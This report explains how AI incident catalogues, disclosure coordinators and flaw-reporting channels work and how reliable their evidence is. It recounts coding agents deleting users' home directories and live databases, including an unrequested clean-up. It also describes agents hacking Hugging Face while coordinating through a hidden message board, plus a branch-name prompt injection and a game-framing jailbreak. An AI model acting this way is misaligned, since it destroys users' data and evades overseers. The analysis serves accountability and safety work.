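# Independent bodies that collect reports of AI failures

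## What are independent collectors of AI failure reports?

Independent collectors of AI failure reports are organisations separate from AI developers, the companies that build AI models or offer them to others. They gather reports of what went wrong with those models, then check, store or pass on the reports. The idea comes from older industries. Carnegie Mellon University founded the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), in 1988, and aviation has long analysed and archived its accidents. The practice is more recent in AI. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the beginnings of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, to late 2018. At the time, companies were repeating one another's mistakes because there was no shared record of them.

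### The path of one report

On 13 July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a live database to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released four days earlier. Lemos was using the model as a coding agent that could run commands by itself, and had asked it for dummy data to test a program locally. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the program's tests and then, while cleaning up, ran a command that empties the table of users and every table linked to it. The command ran on the live database because the address in Lemos's test settings pointed there.

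Lemos made the loss public himself. Three days earlier, the investor Matt Shumer had done the same after an agent running the same model deleted most of the files in Shumer's home directory, and that post drew 4.5 million views. TechCrunch, the Indian Express, The Register and a programmer's blog covered the complaints. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, compiled the record of Lemos's case from those four articles, which are the only evidence on file. Atherton created a separate record for Shumer's case, *Incident 1671*, and linked the two. At this stage, Atherton checked the claims by comparing published accounts and marked what remained unproved with "reportedly" and "alleged".

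The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second catalogue, which collects and classifies news stories automatically. Its entry on the same events, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), combines several users' complaints into one event. The summary and the reasons for calling it an incident are both labelled "AI generated". The OECD's count of AI incidents therefore rose by one that week, while the first catalogue's rose by two.

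OpenAI answered on 16 July. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead there, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to their machine and had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines it to a safe area. The model would try to redefine the variable that stores the location of the home directory, intending to set up a temporary folder, and would then delete the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* recorded. By 20 August it had patched the fault, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). (Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.)

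That explanation fits Shumer's loss well but not Lemos's, in which the agent emptied a database through a wrong address and the home directory was not involved. Anyone reading only that OpenAI had "acknowledged" the deletions could easily miss this difference, which a collector with good records ought to catch.

Here the report was published before the developer responded. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and the public later, on an agreed or fixed schedule. For example, earlier in 2026 a group of them found that an attacker could hide commands in the name of a GitHub branch, a label for one version of a project's code, and so compromise other people who used Codex on the same project. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the finding on 30 March, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Both routes involve the same stages: someone notices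 a failure, a collector or developer takes in the report, somebody checks it, it is stored or passed to whoever can act, the developer responds, and the public learns of it. The routes differ in how early the public learns of the failure, and therefore in how much pressure the developer is under while it decides what to do.

### Incidents, flaws and near misses

Collectors disagree about what they are collecting, so the terms need defining. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source form for reporting AI failures, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy. The loss of Lemos's database meets this definition.

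A flaw is a broader category that covers any condition or behaviour of a system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, even if no one has been harmed yet. GPT-5.6 had such a flaw before any customer used it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's tested behaviour, warned that the model could look for workarounds and take destructive actions instead of asking the user.

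A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Examples are full access without a sandbox and a test setting that points at live data. Longpre and colleagues give "vulnerability" an identical definition and say that safety engineers use the word "hazard" while security specialists use "vulnerability". It is more helpful to reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, like the poisoned branch names in Codex, whereas Lemos's case involved no attacker.

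A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a complaint from the developer Joey Kudish that the agent finished its task, then began a clean-up nobody had asked for and deleted files. This was an incident, even though Kudish restored the files from backups. It would have been a near miss if software had stopped the deletion in time. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* includes Sottiaux's description of an optional review step in Codex that checks for high-risk actions of this kind and rejects them. Every rejection is a near miss, but outsiders will rarely hear of it because the user has nothing to complain about.

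Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, as defined in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has happened, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes in comparing the definitions. The paper adds that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. It also leaves open how to count a failure that recurs, a question the two catalogues answered differently in July.

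The definition a collector chooses determines which reports it keeps. Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that met none of its criteria, including at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The 2022 paper proposed a separate category, the "issue", so that reports of potential harm like these would not be excluded altogether.

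### Evidence from inside and outside

It also matters who produced the evidence. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations of AI systems by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. First-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations are done under contract, and third-party evaluations are done without a contract with the developer. Failure reports can be sorted the same way, so OpenAI's system card is first-party evidence and Lemos's post is third-party evidence.

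Longpre and Appel allow for grey areas, and an outside report on one of 2026's largest AI incidents falls into one. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. They wrote their own report, but it covers only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account runs from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Evidence from closer to the developer tends to be more detailed, but the developer has more say over its scope.

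### Four kinds of collector

Catalogues produce public, searchable records, mostly from news articles and submissions. Researchers, journalists, engineers and people who write standards read them. McGregor says that the Guardian relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis for a story on deepfake fraud, and that the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the database's work. Catalogues cover many incidents, but in little depth. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the Hugging Face break-in as Incident 1604, with 12 reports attached.

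Coordinators first serve the people who can fix a flaw, and then the public. A coordinator takes in a report, sorts it by validity and severity (a step known as triage), passes it to every affected developer and arranges when it becomes public. CERT/CC is the model for this. The public eventually gets a short technical note. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* now lists AI products alongside everything else. In September 2026, it included both a note on wireless earbuds and one on a Hugging Face software library that wrote outside code to disk before checking for consent. CERT/CC can publish even if the developer doesn't respond. When the vendor of MS-Agent, an AI agent that can run commands on its host computer, supplied neither a patch nor a statement, CERT/CC published anyway and told users how to protect themselves (*CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes*). Longpre and Appel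 want a similar body for AI flaws in general, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would also pass reports to data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies.

Other collectors gather first-hand accounts from users, often people with no technical training, and look for patterns across them. Regulators, lawyers and reporters can use these patterns, as can developers willing to look at them. Much of this testimony has no collector. On OpenAI's own forum, in a thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student described asking an older Codex model to remove unneeded files from one project folder and losing 700 gigabytes from across the whole drive. That was months before Lemos and Shumer. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when harm is diffuse, neither the developer nor the business running the system may be able to detect it, so discovery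 depends entirely on the people affected. They find little work on how to help these people report it.

Independent investigators try to establish the causes of a single event, for the developer, regulators and anyone running similar systems. METR and Redwood did this for the Hugging Face attack, focusing on how the agents coordinated through a hidden message board. News articles don't give investigators enough information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what they are likely to need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent could use. The developer or the business that deployed the agent holds most of this.

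### Why developers cannot do this alone

McGregor, who founded the best-known catalogue of the largest outside effort, concedes that companies are in many ways best placed to record AI incidents, because they have the engineers and the operational context. One objection to outside collectors is therefore that they add a layer of people who know less. In the GPT-5.6 case, for example, OpenAI had described the behaviour before release, and it explained the file deletions within a week of the first complaint.

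Independent collectors are useful partly because developers cannot foresee every use of their models. Longpre and colleagues make this point about deployments that nobody considered during development, and Lemos's misdirected test address is a small example. OpenAI's testers could know that the model was prone to destructive shortcuts, but not which users had connected a test suite to a live database. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts it among the main benefits of adverse event reporting, the practice of logging harms as they occur, that a regulator does not have to specify in advance which harms to look for. Automated monitors also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, had reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in running services, which are easier to spot than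 harm to a third party. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

AI failures can also involve more than one company. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that serves car-rental businesses. The agent, a Cursor product that reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, acted through the hosting company Railway, using an access token with very broad permissions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names all of these companies, and it is unclear which one should have received the report. Less than three months later, a different developer's model was also deleting databases. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" because a weakness in one general-purpose system is often present in others. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish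 the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so in practice a researcher's report to one company reaches only that company.

If a company documents harm its product caused, a plaintiff can demand that documentation in court as evidence. McGregor regards this legal risk as a main reason companies have not contributed to shared incident records.

### Five tests for a collector

None of this proves that any given collector does much good. In July, the posts and press coverage came before anything the catalogues published. Atherton's record mentions OpenAI's acknowledgement, so it took its present form after OpenAI had responded. Five tests help to tell useful collectors from ones that make little difference.

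Funding means who pays, and whether the money could stop or come with conditions. The AI Incident Database asks its readers for donations, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors CERT/CC. Access is what a collector can see, which ranges from four news articles to a developer's internal logs. Incentives are the reasons people and companies have to report or keep quiet. Legal exposure covers the risks that reporters and collectors run. For instance, Longpre and Appel warn that terms of service forbidding "reverse engineering" can deter people from looking for flaws. Influence is whether a developer changes anything because of what the collector passed on. It is the hardest of the five to establish, because a developer that fixes a fault seldom says which report prompted the fix.

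## How do public AI incident catalogues work, and how good is their evidence?

Three public catalogues try to cover AI failures of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. All three rely mainly on news stories. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, while the OECD uses software built on language models. The most visible result is that the OECD's catalogue is much larger. In September 2026 it showed about 17,600 entries, while the newest record in the AI Incident Database was number 1697, but neither figure measures how often AI systems cause harm.

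### Human editors at the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil society groups. According to the database's blog, a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, was recruiting its founding staff by March 2022. In 2024 the Collaborative began working with UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. The database was modelled on aviation's accident records and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared numbering system that lets everyone refer to a publicly known software vulnerability by the same name.

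Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and an editor reviews it before it enters the database, but a few people submit most of the reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the whole database as of 10 March 2025. They found that most submitters had sent one report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. Many failures are therefore recorded because someone in this small group happened to see a story about them.

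The editors have a lot of discretion over what to include because their definition of an incident defines "harm" loosely. According to Richards and colleagues, contributors should document harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred. Computer scientists also disagree about what counts as AI, so the AI Incident Database uses a growing set of rules to accept or reject reports. Two records it added in September 2026 show its breadth. In each, an American police officer reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman. The cameras apparently worked as intended, so a catalogue limited to malfunctions would have left both cases out.

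Under the second version of the AI Incident Database's editing guide, editors must stop and consult more detailed instructions when, for example, a date or attribution is disputed, a source is incomplete, a child might be named, or the same event may already be in the database.

That last check matters because each incident is a collection of reports about one event. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, an average of about five reports per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. It is hard to decide where one event stops and another starts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposed category, the "variant", for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. Some similar cases are still recorded separately. The AI Incident Database's spring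 2026 additions include four Croatian records, each about apparently manipulated videos of a different public figure. If one group of scammers made all the videos, another editor could reasonably have counted them as one incident.

Editors label each record with the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people it allegedly harmed. Two research teams have added more detailed labels to part of the collection. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong. Its annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", quote the supporting text and give their reasons, so that later readers can revise the judgement. When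 Paeth and colleagues wrote, the Georgetown labels covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures labels covered 188. Clearer definitions reduced disagreement among annotators but did not eliminate it.

By late September 2026, the highest incident number was 1697 and the highest report number was 7977. These are serial numbers, so the true counts may be slightly lower. The pace of new incidents has picked up. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton counted 108 for November to January. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and Atherton counted 148 for May to July.

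These figures reflect how fast editors work as much as how often AI fails. Lemos's loss in July 2026, for example, became number 1672, although the May-to-July batch had ended at 1618. Editors also add some cases years later. One of the two police records from September 2026 concerns an arrest that a Kansas television station reported in October 2022, and one of the Croatian records concerns videos from 2023. Anyone who plots the database's growth by record number would put all of these cases in the wrong period.

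### Automated news processing at the OECD

The OECD's monitor opened to the public in 2023. Since November 2024 it has relied on language models, in a process that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
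2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, using their summaries. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models then classify the individual articles, and the most common answer wins. If two of three articles about a supposed incident describe only a hazard, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and a set of labels. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software selects by each outlet's ranking in its country.
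5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none matches, the event becomes a new entry.

The OECD classes an event as an incident if it involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor's headline total includes both.

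Automation can label incidents in much more detail than volunteers and researchers can. Users can filter the OECD's entries by industry, type of harm, affected group, the AI system's task and its degree of autonomy, among other things. Automation is also quick, with the OECD's process running daily on events from the previous one to four days. By comparison, the AI Incident Database took about five weeks to add a story from 14 August 2026, in which the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI note-taking tool had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record.

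However, this speed has drawbacks. The monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A long lawsuit or slow investigation could therefore produce several entries for one harm. The model writes each summary when the entry first appears, so the summary reflects the earliest coverage. The OECD also says it does not independently verify the information in the articles.

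In mid-September 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed 17 complete entries dated 12 to 14 September, nine of them incidents and eight hazards. All eight hazards recorded somebody's warning, worry or proposal. One covered a speech by China's minister of state security, and another covered an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about swarms of AI agents. Two apparently covered the same announcement, in which Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of slowing AI development.

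Some of the nine incidents are doubtful too. In one, researchers had shown that AI coding tools could exploit a weakness in the US state of Georgia's voting equipment and match voters to their ballots. The model classified this as realised harm because the researchers had demonstrated the weakness, but most security specialists would call it a vulnerability. Another entry recorded Iowa's plans for spending a legal settlement with Meta, so its date was that of the budget announcement, not the alleged harm to teenagers. Seventeen entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the total includes things other than failures.

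The total is approximate. The front page gave it as "about 17629", but another view of the OECD's page, whose newest entry was two days later, gave about 17,048. Merging or reclassification might explain the drop. The methodology page also gives two rates for new entries, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, an August 2025 article, put that year's average at about 330 a month, which fits the lower rate better.

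### AIAAIC and collectors with a narrower subject

Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository in 2019. It covers more than harm from AI, and can include a public row over an ordinary algorithm. In most other ways it resembles the AI Incident Database. Members of the public can submit cases, editors review them, and the data are free to use. In 2025 Richards and colleagues described both collections as holding hundreds of incidents, mainly from news and trade media, and treated the core data as alike. They chose to study the AI Incident Database only because its structure suited analysis better. An incident's appearance in both catalogues is therefore not independent confirmation, since both entries may rest on the same newspaper article.

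Specialist collectors can apply stricter rules. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI invented, typically citations to judgments that do not exist. A case qualifies when a court has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on such material. This is much stronger evidence than an allegation in the press, because a judge has looked for the cited case and not found it. The database held hundreds of cases by the end of 2025, but it misses every false citation that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

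The Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025, instead gathers first-hand accounts from people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and from their families. Much of this would never reach a newspaper. If someone still has a transcript, it can also show exactly what the chatbot wrote. But the people who come forward have already concluded that the chatbot was to blame, and a transcript alone cannot establish whether the chatbot caused an illness, worsened one or merely recorded it. These accounts can alert doctors and developers to a pattern but cannot show how common it is.

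### What a news story leaves out

Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that the AI Incident Database falls short of its original aim of preventing repeated mistakes, because news reports seldom explain a failure in enough detail for an engineer to avoid it. As an exception, they cite the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, for which the researcher Macrae identified 24 separate sources of risk, ranging from technical faults to the company's culture. Macrae could do this because public investigators had published detailed reports on the crash, but most entries in the database have no comparable reports to draw on.

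Developers could fill the gap, and the database invites them to respond, but few do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found too little reporting by developers and users. It is often unclear which developer to ask. Booth reported in TIME (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) that more than a third of the incidents in the database since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton gave Booth the example of scams on Facebook or Instagram, where the coverage implicates Meta, which owns the platforms, but does not identify the tool the scammers used.

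Engineers can learn little from many of the newer entries. Booth found that, since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake has worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues note that this creates a problem for the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which is meant to record technical causes, because there is little to record when nothing malfunctioned.

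Paeth and colleagues separate facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that are unattainable for anyone. Facts may be unavailable because a company keeps the relevant logs private. They may be unattainable because the logs never existed, someone destroyed them, or a customer modified the system so heavily that its original maker cannot reconstruct what it did. Mandatory reporting would help only with unavailable facts.

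Claims about causation often belong in the second group, because saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it. One record from September 2026 concerns a man accused of stabbing three young children in Zürich in 2024. According to the indictment, he used ChatGPT in planning the attack. Readers cannot tell with confidence from a news report or a chat log whether the attack would have happened anyway. So although the record is useful evidence of the reported chatbot use, it only weakly supports the claim that the chatbot made a difference.

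### Harms that do not fit into one entry

Several of the other lessons Paeth and colleagues drew from the 750-plus incidents concern harms that are hard to date or count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended because many children went into foster care. An editor can file the scandal as one incident or as one for every family, and that choice would greatly change a graph of incidents over time.

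Repeated failures cause a similar problem. A popular chatbot with a small error rate may mislead thousands of people in nearly the same way. Several crashes may involve the same model of car, and the published reports may lack the technical details needed to tell whether they had the same cause. If an editor records every case, common products dominate the database, but if only one representative case is recorded, the count no longer reflects how many people were harmed.

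Some harms are visible only across a whole population. Incident 348 in the database concerns a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is hard to identify any one viewer whom a recommendation harmed, but the combined effect on public debate could be serious. The editors include such cases but acknowledge that they are the hardest to analyse or compare with others. News-based catalogues probably undercount them badly, because reporters need an event to write about rather than a gradual shift in what millions of people see.

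### A test case: harm to workers

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether a policymaker could use the catalogues to find out if AI harms workers. Ledford searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database on 1 August 2024.

The OECD search was simple because the monitor had a "workers" label for the affected group. Filtering for that label, the United States and January 2023 onwards returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The label was crude, covering both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build AI systems. The monitor marked 35% of the worker entries as future threats, against 25% of entries overall, so around 210 of the 600 described harm that had not yet happened. The share of future threats was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Hollywood strikes over AI had received heavy coverage, and Ledford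 suspects that the press overrepresents that industry.

The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and their 3,545 reports and searched for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The searches matched 266 reports from about 126 incidents. After checking these by hand and leaving out speculation about the future, Ledford judged that 57 incidents were about labour. No search term worked well by itself. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but the term missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant.

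The figures of 600 and 57 are not comparable measures of harm to workers, because the OECD's 600 combines incidents and threats labelled by software, while the 57 are harms that had occurred, selected by a researcher. Ledford concluded that the catalogues were not detailed and reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. The OECD has since replaced the classification software that Ledford examined, so the criticism of its labels may be partly out of date. However, the catalogues still depend on news reports and take on whichever account the press preferred. When Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down female applicants, for example, some reports blamed sexist data while others praised automated hiring.

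### Why a rising count does not mean rising harm

Booth reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database.

A catalogue can grow faster even when AI systems cause no more incidents than before, because the share of incidents that reach it can rise. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year and that each has a 2% chance of reaching the catalogue, which gains about 20 entries. If there are another 1,000 incidents the next year but the chance rises to 6%, the number of new entries triples to about 60.

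Smaller changes than one might expect can raise the share of incidents that reach a catalogue from 2% to 6%. If journalists cover 4% of incidents and people submit half of those stories, 2% reach the catalogue. If journalists then cover 8% and people submit three-quarters, 6% do, because the doubling in coverage is multiplied by the 50% rise in the submission rate. Conversely, if the number of harmful incidents tripled while reporters lost interest and each incident's chance of being catalogued fell by two-thirds, the count would stay the same.

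Public incident catalogues supply neither the total number of AI incidents nor the rate per use. Even a perfect count would not give the rate, which also depends on how much the systems are used. If incidents double from 1,000 to 2,000 while uses grow from 10 million to 40 million, the total harm doubles but the risk per use halves. A regulator worried about the burden on hospitals needs the total, while someone deciding whether a product has improved needs the rate.

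The OECD offers a partial correction by comparing incidents and hazards with all the AI news it detects. On its monitor's front page, it notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. Both can happen at once. If a monitor finds 10 incidents among 1,000 AI events one day and 20 among 2,500 on a later day, the count has doubled while the share has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. In a January 2026 conference talk on the same monitor, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable, so the trend may depend on the period chosen.

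Measuring incident coverage as a share of all AI news keeps a general increase in AI journalism from looking like an increase in failures. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, so a falling share is weak evidence of better safety, though it is sometimes read that way. Every article about a stock price or a product launch lowers the share, even if nobody uses AI more safely or more often.

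The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' share of coverage has grown, some themes' share has risen and then fallen, and others' has declined. Because these are proportions, a "declining" theme may have as many stories as before, or more, if other themes have grown faster.

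This shift in attention can also distort comparisons between types of incident within one catalogue. Booth, for example, reported that incidents involving malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The difference would reflect a real change in the mix if journalists' interest in every type of AI failure had grown equally, but the OECD's findings suggest that coverage of different themes moves separately. An eightfold rise may be too large for changing press interest to explain fully, but the catalogue alone cannot show how much of it is real. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, is working with the AI Incident Database and others to borrow techniques from disease surveillance, which has long dealt with patchy reports.

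The catalogues are better evidence that a type of failure has happened than of how often it happens. A hospital choosing an AI note-taker, for example, can learn from the Australian case that such a tool may invent drug use. Richards and colleagues argue that the records are also useful evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure, which news reports describe better than they describe the software.

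### Counting reports against a known population

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central body that collects reports about one specific AI system. People who use the system, or are subject to its decisions, would report whenever they thought something had gone wrong. The body would combine the reports over time and compare them with what it knows about everyone who interacts with the system. This would supply part of the denominator that incident catalogues lack.

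The comparison is between a group's share of reports and its share of users. Suppose a health chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 are over 65. The collector receives 200 reports of dangerous advice, 80 of them from people over 65. This group makes up 20% of users but 40% of reports, so it appears twice as often as expected from its size. About 0.4% of older users have complained, compared with 0.15% of younger ones, a ratio of about 2.7.

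To get from complaints to harm requires an assumption. If mistaken reports are rare, then for any group:

share of users who report = share of users harmed × chance that a harmed user reports

If older and younger users are equally likely to report a harm, older users really do come to harm 2.7 times as often. This holds whether that likelihood is 1% or 50%, because it cancels out when the collector compares the groups. But if older users are 2.7 times as likely to report the same harm, the two groups may face identical risks.

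Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn the comparison into a statistical test for subgroups that are disproportionately likely to have harmful experiences. A subgroup can be defined by any combination of recorded features. Reports come in one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary test after each one will eventually see a "significant" result by luck. The researchers therefore use a sequential test, which allows continuous checking while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. They also correct for the number of subgroups, because testing many at once creates more chances for a false alarm.

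In tests on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found the higher-risk groups that earlier research had already identified, using only a fraction of the data the original discoveries had required. This is encouraging because collectors want to catch problems early, but rediscovering known patterns is easier than finding unknown ones in a new AI product.

The test detects uneven harm. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to everyone at the same rate, each group would file reports in proportion to its share of users, and no group would stand out. The test also can't measure total harm unless the collector knows how many harmed people don't report it. A coordinated campaign of false complaints from one group could look just like a real disparity. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation: Mechanism Design & Modeling Considerations*, a follow-up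 workshop paper, treats how reporting behaviour affects the design of such a system as a key open question.

Public records show who applied for a mortgage or received a vaccine, but for a commercial chatbot, the developer usually holds the best information about who uses it and how often. An outside collector could survey users to estimate their age or location, but it would struggle to describe narrower groups, such as teenagers who talk to a chatbot late at night. Concentrated harm may be most likely to go unnoticed in these narrower groups.

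## How does a flaw report reach the developers it concerns?

Incident catalogues rely on published accounts, so they are of little use to someone who has found a flaw that nobody has written about yet. That person usually has to tell each company separately, and some affected companies never hear of it.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce material its safeguards should block. The same wording works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no one has used it to cause harm yet. To warn all three companies, the researcher has to find three forms and describe the flaw three times, in different formats. OpenAI has two forms, one for security flaws and another for unwanted content, and a jailbreak could belong on either.

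Three companies then know about the jailbreak. Developers whose models the researcher did not test don't know about it, even if it works on their models too. Neither do companies that have built apps on any of these models, unless the developer tells them. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) suggest that a responsible researcher might want to report a flaw like this to a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

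Some finders do reach several companies. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed that it could bypass the guardrails of AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, by leading the underlying model to respond as if it were playing a game. Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026) reports that, according to LayerX, the companies have fixed the problem. But a security company has commercial reasons to do this work. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists the usual alternatives as an email to one developer, which may vanish, and a social media post that shames the company.

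### What companies will not accept

A company may not consider a report even if it is sent through the right form. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, including makers of apps and data tools as well as model developers. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports. The rest accepted reports without paying or only gave a contact address.

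Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. They were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. They also usually accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model by querying it (in scope in 9 of 10 mentions). By contrast, jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 mentions, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, and hallucinations in 1 of 7. The pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small.

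The three companies would have handled the researcher's jailbreak differently. Google rejected jailbreak reports on the grounds that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, but it had a separate channel for abuse risks. OpenAI argued that flaws in a model's behaviour do not suit a bounty programme because the company cannot fix them directly, and it offered another channel without rewards. Anthropic had expanded its bounty programme to cover weaknesses in its safeguards, although Longpre and colleagues describe that programme as invite-only.

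The companies have a point that these flaws are hard to fix. A programmer can correct a faulty permission check once, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many rewordings that still work. This difficulty is a better argument against paying for every jailbreak than against tracking them. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for monitoring safety problems, without insisting that bounty programmes cover them.

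Independent evaluators also have to decide which flaws to treat as security problems. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of request, among the few safeguard weaknesses that Transluce handles like traditional security flaws, telling developers before the public. The policy puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Its definition of a security vulnerability requires that a specific fix be feasible, which is the point OpenAI disputes.

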